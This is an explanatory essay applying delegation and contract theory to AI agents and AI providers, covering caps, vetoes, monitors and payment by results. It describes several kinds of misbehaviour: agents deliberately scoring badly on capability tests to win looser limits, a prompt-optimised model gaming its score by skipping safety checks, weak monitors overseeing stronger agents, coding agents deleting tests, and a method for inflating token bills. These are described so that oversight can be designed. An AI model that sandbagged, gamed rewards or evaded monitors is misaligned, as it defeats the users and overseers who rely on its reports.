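Bengt Holmström (1984) proved that a range of permitted choices is the best limit in cases like this one, with a uniform prior, squared losses and a constant bias. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) extend the analysis to other cases and find that a range is best when the two parties' preferences are similar enough. Otherwise a gap in the permitted choices can help. Suppose a timid agent wants to invest 0.4 + 0.2x, which hardly responds to x. If it chooses freely, the user loses 0.053. If she permits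 only 0.25 and 0.75, it picks the higher share exactly when x is above 0.5, and she loses 0.021.

### Why delegation often beats talk

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that a principal does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by communicating with it, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with her uncertainty. If she keeps the decision, the agent blurs its message to influence her, and she loses detail. Delegating lets the agent use everything it knows, though its choice will be b away from her best one. At b = 0.08, delegation leaves her 0.08 away from the best share, while the vaguest message in the best talk equilibrium can leave her 0.33 away.

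This ranking assumes that the agent exaggerates strategically. The language models in the savings game mostly reported x + b, so a user would do as well by believing their reports as by delegating to them.

In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official garbles the junior's messages, which weakens the junior's incentive to distort them. For some degrees of conflict, this makes listening better for the minister than delegating, when it would otherwise be worse.

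#### Overruling and vetoes

Delegation works only if the user lets the agent's choice stand. If the agent invests 0.58, the user can infer that the best share is 0.50 and will want to move the money back. An agent that expects this will invest more to begin with, and the two are back to cheap talk. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a principal who deals with a long series of agents and so must consider how her response to each one affects her dealings with later ones. They find that when the bias is small, a threshold like the savings cap is best for almost all distributions of the state.

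Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose the user can reject a proposed investment and invest 0.5 instead. If the agent always proposes x + 0.08, she should reject its proposals when x is between 0.42 and 0.58, since 0.5 is then closer to x. Suppose x is 0.55. The agent wants 0.63 but expects a rejection, so it proposes 0.67. She accepts because she thinks x is 0.59, and her error is 0.12 instead of the 0.08 it would have been without a veto.

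Many AI agents ask for approval before they act, which gives the user a veto. The example suggests that fixed limits correct a small, steady bias better than case-by-case approval does. It doesn't count against approval when the main danger is a gross mistake, because the user can catch one without knowing x.

Approval may also give the user less control than it appears to. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. They argued that overload and urgency, among other things, shift real authority to a subordinate. A user who receives 200 approval requests a day and has time to read 20 has formal authority over all of them, but the agent in effect decides the other 180. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate with more real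 authority shows more initiative, which partly makes up for the loss of control. An AI agent that works just as hard under close supervision may not provide this benefit.

### When the user should keep the decision

A user who already knows a lot has less to gain from delegating. Suppose she has narrowed x to a range of width w. Deciding alone, she would pick the midpoint and lose w²/12. Full delegation beats this only if w is more than about 3.5 times b, so at b = 0.08 she should not delegate fully if her range is narrower than 0.28. A cap on the agent's choices helps until the range shrinks to 2b, or 0.16, below which the best limit leaves the agent no choice.

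Squared losses on a scale from 0 to 1 also leave out irreversible harm. At b = 0.08, capped delegation reduces the user's expected loss by about 0.02 compared with talk. If letting the agent act adds a 2 per cent chance of a mistake with a loss of 1, such as a transfer to a fraudster, that advantage disappears. A cap on the share invested does not prevent this mistake, so she needs a separate limit on where the money can go.

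If the user does not know the direction of the agent's bias, she needs to set both a minimum and a maximum for its choice. If a misaligned agent would do as much harm as possible, the best limits are the edges of the trust region, such as 0.36 and 0.64 when the agent is aligned with probability 0.75. Her loss is the same whether she pulls an extreme report back to the edge or forbids the agent to go beyond it.

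### Hidden preferences and hidden abilities

The savings cap assumes that the user knows b and that the agent can make any investment. Bergemann and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, its beliefs, the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain, and the designer is uncertain about all of these. She first commits to rules for what she will recommend and reward after each possible report. The agent then reports its type, receives a recommendation, learns something about the state and acts. An infinite penalty amounts to a ban, so the model covers permissions as well as rewards.

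A report here means anything the designer observes before deciding what to allow, such as a test score, a proposed action or a record from a trial period. When a report is about ability, an agent can hide an ability it has but cannot fake one it lacks. For example, an agent that can write a working program can also submit a broken one, but an agent that cannot write a working program will fail the test.

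The rules have to make it optimal for the agent both to report its type honestly and to follow the recommendation. Ruling out false reports and disobedience separately is not enough, because an agent might gain only by combining them. Bergemann and colleagues prove that any outcome the designer can achieve under some set of rules can also be achieved under rules that make honesty and obedience optimal, so she can limit her search to rules of this kind.

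The outcomes a user can get from the agent depend on what she can measure. If she learns the state but not the agent's action, she can score the agent's beliefs as she would score a forecast, but she cannot separate agents by their preferences or abilities. If she observes the action but not the state, she can set limits such as the savings cap. If she measures both exactly, she can reward each action according to the state and get the outcome she wants.

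### When tests can sort agents

Companies often use a model's scores on capability tests to decide what to let it do. Bergemann and colleagues ask when this helps if the agent can choose to score badly. In their version of the savings game, an agent's ability is the largest action it can carry out, and the designer knows how bias varies with ability. She sets a cap for each test score.

Suppose the user is equally likely to have either of two agents. The less able one can invest at most 95 per cent of her savings, perhaps because it has access to fewer markets, and the more able one can invest all of them. One has a bias of 0.04 and the other a bias of 0.20. The table shows the cap the user would choose for each agent if she knew which one she had.

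| | Cap for the less able agent | Cap for the abler agent |
|---|---|---|
| The abler agent is less biased | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| The abler agent is more biased | 0.95 | 0.80 |

If the more capable agent is less biased, it gets the looser cap by demonstrating its ability. The other agent would also like that cap but cannot demonstrate the same ability, so the user does as well as if she knew each agent's type.

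If the abler agent is more biased, it would score badly to get the looser cap. To remove this incentive, the cap must not fall as the score rises. The user then does best to set one cap of about 0.86 for both agents, which makes the test useless. When bias first rises and then falls with ability, she should set a common cap for a middle group and a looser one for agents that prove they are very able.

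Even in the favourable case, the gain can be small. In this example, sorting the agents lowers her average loss from 0.0161 under a common cap to 0.0154. She also has to know whether abler agents are more or less biased, which she cannot learn from the test scores alone.

Tests can also reveal preferences. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows that a principal who commits to enough tests can screen out or discipline misaligned agents almost perfectly, provided the agents cannot tell tests from real use.

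These models end with a single real decision, as in Fudenberg and Liang, where the hospital chooses patients and repeated interaction is left to future research. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework of Bergemann and colleagues to many periods and distinguishes capability, what an agent can do, from authorization, what the rules permit it to do. The designer can then reward good behaviour today with authorization later. But an agent's freedom should not necessarily grow steadily. In one version of his model, restrictions due to the agent's initial private information fade over time, while those due to actions the designer cannot observe may persist.

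### Average alignment and certainty about it

A developer may have to choose between a training method that leaves a larger but predictable bias and one that leaves a smaller average bias but more uncertainty about it. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and interpretability, meaning how precisely the designer knows the bias. If the bias has mean m and standard deviation σ, the user's expected loss under full delegation is m² + σ², so the squared average bias and the variance add equally to the loss.

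They prove that if the bias is never negative and not too large, the best limit is a single cap at

1 − √(m² + σ²)

Offering the agent a choice of limits does not help, because the most biased agents would pick the loosest. The table compares two methods for which full delegation causes the same loss.

| Possible bias | Mean | Best cap | Loss from full delegation | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
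| 0.10 for certain | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.02 or 0.14, equally likely | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0084 |

The uncertain method is slightly better under a cap, because the cap restrains the agent most when its bias turns out to be large. A designer who can set a cap may accept more uncertainty to get a lower average bias. In an example by Bergemann and colleagues, the designer would choose a mean bias of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11 under full delegation, but a mean of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.20 under a cap.

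For a given average bias, being more certain of the agent's bias usually still helps the user. Removing a small amount of variance lowers the loss by about 0.88 times that amount when the average bias is 0.04, and by about 0.64 times when it is 0.12. Certainty helps more when the agent is well aligned because the user gives it more freedom. The effect can reverse when the average bias is very high. At an average of 0.31, more uncertainty reduces the loss once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.22.

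Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows the mean and the variance. The problem is harder with an unfamiliar agent, because the designer may not know either, or may be wrong about the direction of the bias.

### Letting a second agent set the limits

A user could ask a weaker AI system, the monitor, to supervise a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the monitor has its own bias and can observe the strong agent's bias but not the state. Suppose the monitor wants to invest 0.1 more than is best for the user. The table shows the user's loss when the strong agent is unbiased and when its bias is 0.3.

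| What the monitor may do | Strong agent unbiased | Strong agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or fix the investment at 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which investments to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards makes the strong agent do exactly what the monitor wants, so the user faces the monitor's bias instead of the agent's. Giving the monitor this power is best for her if the strong agent is biased with a probability above about 12 per cent. Below about 9 per cent, she should let the monitor only approve or reject, because with more power it would push up an unbiased agent's investments. Between these two levels, letting the monitor choose which investments are permitted is best.

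In theory, the user can avoid the monitor's bias completely by letting the monitor choose only from a menu of reward schedules, each of which cancels one possible bias of the strong agent. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the strong agent makes an extreme investment in some states, which the monitor would dislike more than it likes getting its own way. But the monitor might pick the wrong schedule by mistake. If the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, the extreme investment has to be at least 1.56. If the monitor understates the strong agent's bias by 0.05, that investment occurs 5 per cent of the time, and the user loses about 0.02 on average.

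### One task or every task

A user may also have to choose how many kinds of decision to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* compares an agent she would trust with every possible decision to one she would trust only in a certain context.

If the agent shares the user's values, trusting it with every decision requires what the paper calls total trust: whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect the same. If its values may differ from hers, a further theorem shows that this trust also requires near-perfect alignment. If she knew the agent's beliefs and values and still strictly preferred one option to another, the agent would have to strictly prefer it too.

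The requirement is so strict because it has to hold for every conceivable decision, and a single disagreement is enough to break it. Suppose the best share is 0.50 and the savings agent has a bias of 0.08. If the only permitted investments are 0.52 and 0.58, the agent picks 0.58. A user who knew that x was close to 0.50 would have done better to choose 0.52 herself. She can still gain from letting the agent manage her savings in general, because she rarely faces that particular choice with that knowledge.

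A user can trust an agent in one context even when their beliefs differ greatly. Suppose a user will have the chance to buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains, but does not yet know the price. She thinks rain is 50 per cent likely. The agent's estimate will be either 60 or 40 per cent, and she knows that the agent is underconfident, since it always rains when the estimate is 60 per cent and never when it is 40 per cent. If the bet costs 50 cents, she expects to break even by deciding alone and to gain 25 cents by delegating. If it costs 90 cents, the agent will reject it. She would accept it if she knew that the agent's estimate was 60 per cent, but deciding alone she would also reject it. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by delegating as by deciding alone.

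#### Scoring the decision to delegate

To weigh such cases, the paper scores a way of making decisions by its expected losses minus its expected gains, so a lower score is better. Losses include accepting bad gambles and missing good ones. The user should delegate if the agent's score is no higher than her own. The comparison also accounts for the agent's reach, which is the range of decisions available to it.

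In one example, Alice and Bob open boxes whenever the average payoff is at least zero. They have the same values and beliefs, but Bob has access to two more boxes.

| Equally likely payoffs | Average | Opened? | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Bob |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Bob |

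If Alice and Bob are each equally likely to face any box within reach, Alice's score is −0.11 and Bob's is −1.57, so she should delegate. Delegating raises her average payoff from 0.67 to 1.90. She would still gain if Bob charged her less than 1.23 per box, even though the charge would put his interests in conflict with hers.

Average payoffs are a safer guide than this score, which counts a winning gamble twice, as a gain if the user accepts it and as a loss if she rejects it. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win 10 or lose 15. Accepting it loses 2.5 on average, while rejecting it loses nothing, so she should reject it. But the score counts a loss of 2.5 for accepting and 5 for rejecting, so the rule favours accepting.

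Better information does not always make up for misalignment. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If Alice decides for herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but he values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. If she delegates to him, she gets 1.92 on average.

Giving an agent more powers can also make delegation riskier. If it can borrow in the user's name or sign contracts for her, it may face decisions with much worse possible outcomes than any she would face alone. She can withhold those powers and still let it choose freely among the funds.

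## Paying for work the user cannot observe

A cap on an agent's investments works because the user can see how much it invests. Often, though, she sees only the finished work, such as a summary or a piece of code, and not how the provider produced it. The provider may have run a cheaper model than the one she asked for, and because a model's output varies from run to run, one poor result doesn't prove that it did. Economists call this problem of hidden action moral hazard, and the standard remedy is to pay according to results.

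### A cheaper model behind the same name

Suppose the good model costs the provider 2 per task, and its work passes the user's test 90 per cent of the time. A cheap model costs 1 and passes 70 per cent of the time. Under a flat fee, the provider earns more by running the cheap model. If the user instead pays w for each pass and nothing for a failure, the good model is at least as profitable when

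0.9w − 2 ≥ 0.7w − 1

so w must be at least 5. The user then expects to pay 4.5 for work that costs the provider 2. She cannot pay less, because at 5 per pass the provider would also make 2.5 by running the cheap model.

At this price, she will sometimes choose the cheap model even when the good one is worth its extra running cost. Suppose a pass is worth v to her. The good model adds 0.2v and costs 1 more to run, so it is worth running when v is above 5. But she could buy the cheap model's work for a flat fee of 1, and the good model's work costs her 3.5 more than that, so she buys the good model's work only if v is above 17.5.

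The user can pay less if the test distinguishes better between the two models. If the cheap model passed only 50 per cent of the time, a payment of 2.5 per pass would be enough, and the user would expect to pay 2.25. If it passed 45 per cent of the time or less, she would expect to pay only the good model's cost of 2.

She can also judge several tasks together. If she pays 6.25 only when two tasks both pass, the provider does equally well with either model, and her expected payment per task falls from 4.5 to about 2.5. With three tasks it falls to 2, but even a provider that always ran the good model would go unpaid 27 per cent of the time.

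### Payment per token

Most providers charge by the token, a word or part of a word that the model produces. This has the same flaw as a flat fee, since the provider earns as much for a token from a cheap model as for one from a good model. It also gives the provider a reason to make answers longer.

A provider that bills by the token can even charge more for the same text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the user could not tell.

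If providers had to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, users could detect the crudest overcharging, because some ways of splitting a word into tokens are very improbable. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. In their method, the provider splits some tokens, checks whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it is not.

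An experiment tested this method on 600 chatbot prompts, with settings that make a model's output unusually varied. With Llama-3.2-1B, the method inflated the bill by up to 11.2 per cent when the model chose from the most likely tokens making up 99 per cent of the probability, and by up to 0.28 per cent when the limit was 90 per cent. The experiment shows that a provider could inflate bills this way, but it is not evidence that any provider does.

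Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only pricing by character removes this incentive. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $2.50 per million characters and keep the same average profit margin. Its margin would vary from text to text, because its costs still depend on the number of tokens. Pricing by character does not solve the other problems, because the provider is still paid more for long answers and as much for a cheap model's text as for a good model's.

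### Payment as a statistical test

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, proposed paying for quality instead. They proved that the cheapest contract of this kind is a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. The test asks whether the work came from the good model. In the example above, a pass counts as "yes", which is a true positive for 90 per cent of the good model's work and a false positive for 70 per cent of the cheap model's. If the provider saves at most b by switching models, the lowest expected payment is

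b / (1 − false-positive rate / true-positive rate)

provided this covers the provider's costs. With b = 1 it gives 1/(1 − 0.7/0.9) = 4.5, as before.

The user needs to know only an upper limit on what the provider could save, not its exact costs. If she knew only that the saving was at most 1.5, she would have to offer 7.5 per pass and expect to pay 6.75.

Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from the benchmark scores of Llama 2 and Code Llama models of three sizes. The contracts for code cost more on the easier set of problems, where the small models did almost as well as the large one. Not knowing the provider's costs raised the payment by about 15 per cent.

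For chat answers that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, the contract with the lowest expected payment paid only for the highest grade. It paid $4.82 per million tokens on average and up to $12.20. Another contract paid nothing for the lowest grade, a basic rate for the middle grades and a bonus for the highest. It paid $5.48 on average but never more than $6.63. The models tested are old, the costs of running them are rough estimates from electricity prices, and no real provider had to respond to the contracts.

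### Deciding when to inspect

A user can save money by starting with a cheap check and paying for a closer review only when it is likely to help. Suppose a review costs 1 and approves 90 per cent of the good model's work that passes the first check, but only half of the cheap model's. If she pays the provider only for approved work, she can induce it to run the good model for an average payment of 2. Reviews cost another 0.9 on average, so the total is 2.9 instead of 4.5.

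*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that fix in advance which results of a cheap first check lead to an inspection, and what the user pays in each case. In the paper's first test, the provider could answer questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. For the inspection, a human compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

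Under the best contract, the user paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspection. She had short answers inspected and paid $0.47 for those judged better than GPT-4 Turbo's. Length was informative because GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. The contract made GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice. Assuming that an answer better than GPT-4 Turbo's is worth $2 to the user, it left her with $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than the best non-adaptive contract did.

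In a second experiment, on software repairs, the user ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, it was best to run them after both initial tests passed. When they cost more, it was best to run them only after both failed, and when they were very expensive, it was best not to run them at all.

Random inspection seems to save even more. In the example above, the user could review a tenth of passing work and pay ten times as much for whatever the review approves, which would cut the cost of reviews from 0.9 to 0.09 per task. Reviewing even less and paying even more would always be cheaper, so no best contract exists. In practice, nobody can promise unlimited payments, and few providers would agree to go unpaid almost every time. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if the user cannot commit to a rate of inspection, or if an inspection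 can only lower the payment.

### Users who can leave at any time

Users can usually leave a service whenever they like, and this can remove the provider's incentive to run a better model under a contract that pays for results. Suppose a user pays 5 per pass but leaves as soon as one task succeeds, because she needs only one working program. The provider receives 5 whichever model it runs. The good model needs 1.11 attempts on average, for a total cost of 2.22, and the cheap one needs 1.43, for a total cost of 1.43. The cheap model is therefore more profitable however much the user pays per pass.

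*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that payment per pass fails in this way whenever the ratio of the good model's cost to the cheap model's exceeds the ratio of their pass rates. On a public leaderboard for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 1.22 times as many tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much. A contract that pays only if every task passes fails for a different reason. If the user leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it may as well run the cheap model.

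Under their remedy, the user pays a fixed sum when she leaves, but only if the record is at least as likely to have come from the good model as from the cheap one. In the example, a failure is three times as likely with the cheap model as with the good one, and a pass is 0.78 times as likely, so it takes at least five passes to outweigh one failure. If the user will send at most two tasks and may leave after the first, she has to promise about 6.56, compared with 6.25 if she were certain to send both.

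A provider that runs the good model can still be unlucky and lose its payment. The user could reduce this risk by withholding payment only when the record is at least ten times as likely under the cheap model as under the good one. However, a single failure is only three times as likely under the cheap model, so she would always pay if she left after one task. A provider that expected her to leave that early would run the cheap model.

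Velasevic and colleagues also used the leaderboard's accuracy and cost figures to calculate a contract that makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable for the provider than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The same contract would deter the provider from substituting any other Claude model on the list. In general, a contract designed to deter the use of one substitute may not deter the use of another, even one that is both less accurate and more expensive.

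All these contracts require a user who can set the terms. Velasevic and colleagues assume that she has enough bargaining power, or can join with others who do. A large hospital group might negotiate such a contract, but most people accept the listed price. They would benefit only if providers offered payment by results to attract customers.

### Paying a share of the value

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider a business that performs tasks with publicly available models. It chooses both the model and how many tokens to spend, and the user sees only how accurate the results are. She pays a fixed share α of their value. With x tokens, after an initial stretch that produces no answers, a model's accuracy is

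M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, in the same units as the value of the results, the business makes the most profit by spending

x = (1/k) × ln(αMk/c)

tokens after the initial stretch. A larger share therefore buys more effort, and above a certain threshold it also pays the business to switch to the better model.

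Sreenivas and Larson estimated that Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters could reach 50 per cent accuracy on mathematics problems, and the 3-billion version 82 per cent. They assumed that the larger model cost four times as much per token. The predicted threshold for using the larger model was a share of 36.7 per cent. Their formulas imply that accuracy jumps from about 47 to 70 per cent at that point. The user then keeps more of the value by offering 36.7 per cent than by offering about 14 per cent, the best share for the small model.

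The researchers then had a simple learning algorithm play the role of the business. It tried combinations of model and token budget on real problems and learned from the profits. It switched models at a share of 40.9 per cent. Across the pairs of models tested, the share at which it switched was typically within 10 to 15 per cent of the prediction. For one pair, the better model was too expensive to be worth using at any share, and the algorithm never chose it.

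### Do the models respond to payment?

The contracts discussed so far give incentives to whoever pays for the computing and keeps the revenue, usually the provider. An AI model does neither, so a contract with the provider affects the model only through what the provider does with the model. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models themselves respond to rewards for hidden effort.

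In one version of Malenfant's game, a model could either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee to look up a danger facing another agent. Looking it up made the team succeed, which was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share of that. With a fee of 0.10, looking up the danger always benefited the team, but it earned the model more than the easy question only if the model's share was above 45 per cent. Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions per model.

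GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched at close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. But Opus looked up the danger in 46.3 per cent of the cases where this gave it a net loss, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9 per cent. Both understood the payoffs perfectly when asked. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe.

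Fable 5 was much less generous when its partner was another model rather than a script. With a model as its partner, it looked up the danger in 56 per cent of cases when looking was free and in 6 per cent when the fee was 0.15. The rewards were only points described in a prompt, so the results do not show that a model would work harder for a promised payment.

### When the agent has the wrong picture of the world

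A contract that would motivate a well-informed agent can fail with a misinformed one. Suppose an AI agent does respond to payment and chooses between a careful method and a quick one, with the same costs and pass rates as the two models above. A payment of 5 per pass should be just enough to make it careful. But if the agent wrongly believes that the careful method passes only 80 per cent of the time, it expects the extra care to earn it 0.5 and cost it 1, so the user would have to offer 10 per pass to make it careful.

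An error can also work in the user's favour. If the agent believes that the quick method passes only half the time, a payment of 2.5 per pass is enough to make it careful. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) found that in small, randomly generated worlds, the user on average promised more to a misinformed agent than to a well-informed one but ended up paying less, because the agent overestimated how often it would earn the payments.

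To use the right contract, the user has to find out what the agent believes. The method of Yılmaz and colleagues starts with a list of possible pictures of the world, all equally likely. In each round, the user

1. draws one picture at random according to its current probability,
2. calculates the contract that would serve her best if the agent held that picture, and
3. watches what the agent does and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

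The user learns which kind of agent she has from its choices, not from the results, because the results depend on how the world really works. In the example, if she offered 7 per pass, a well-informed agent would be careful and a misinformed one would be quick, so she could identify the agent from a single choice. If she offered 12, both would be careful and she would learn nothing about which she has.

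In simulations with 300 candidate pictures, the method settled on the right one when each round had three steps. With one step per round, it sometimes kept wrong candidates because the agent rarely reached the situations that would have distinguished them from the right one. When the true picture was missing from the list, the method did not reliably settle on the closest one. Small errors about the agent's beliefs could also lead to large losses for the user.

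The simulations did not involve language models, and the method requires the user to know how the world really works, what each action costs the agent and which action it took. If she can observe the action, she may be able to pay for it directly. If the agent's error is honest, correcting it may be easier than designing a contract around it, provided the agent believes her.

### What the payment leaves out

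Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that paying for work that is easy to measure draws effort away from work that is hard to measure. For example, a teacher paid by test scores may neglect what the tests leave out. The best contract may then be a fixed wage.

Suppose an agent can spend ten extra steps on a program. Each step raises the chance of passing the user's tests by 2 percentage points if spent on the tests, or lowers the chance of a hidden flaw by 1 point if spent on security. A pass is worth 20 to the user and a flaw would cost her 100, so a step is worth 0.4 to her on the tests and 1 on security. Payment per pass gives the provider a reason to spend all ten steps on the tests. A fixed fee removes that reason but restores the incentive to run the cheap model.

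The same thing can happen when a reward shapes the AI system itself. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the prompt of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score in the game. The score rewarded correct final choices but not the checking that was supposed to produce them. The team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the model almost stopped looking up dangers. It had learned that the most attractive option was always unsafe. When he changed the game so that this was no longer true, success fell to 12.5 per cent in one version and to zero in another.

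Measuring more things does not fully solve the problem, because nobody can list every case in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. In one example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase that the reward does not mention. A human worker whose contract also omits the vase would walk around it, because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps in the contract. The paper argues that AI systems will also need some way to supply such unwritten terms.

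A contract that pays for passed tests may likewise not specify whether a coding agent can delete a test or copy customer records into its code. The user can forbid both once she thinks of them. She can also deny the agent access to the records, which prevents it from misusing them in ways she has not thought of.
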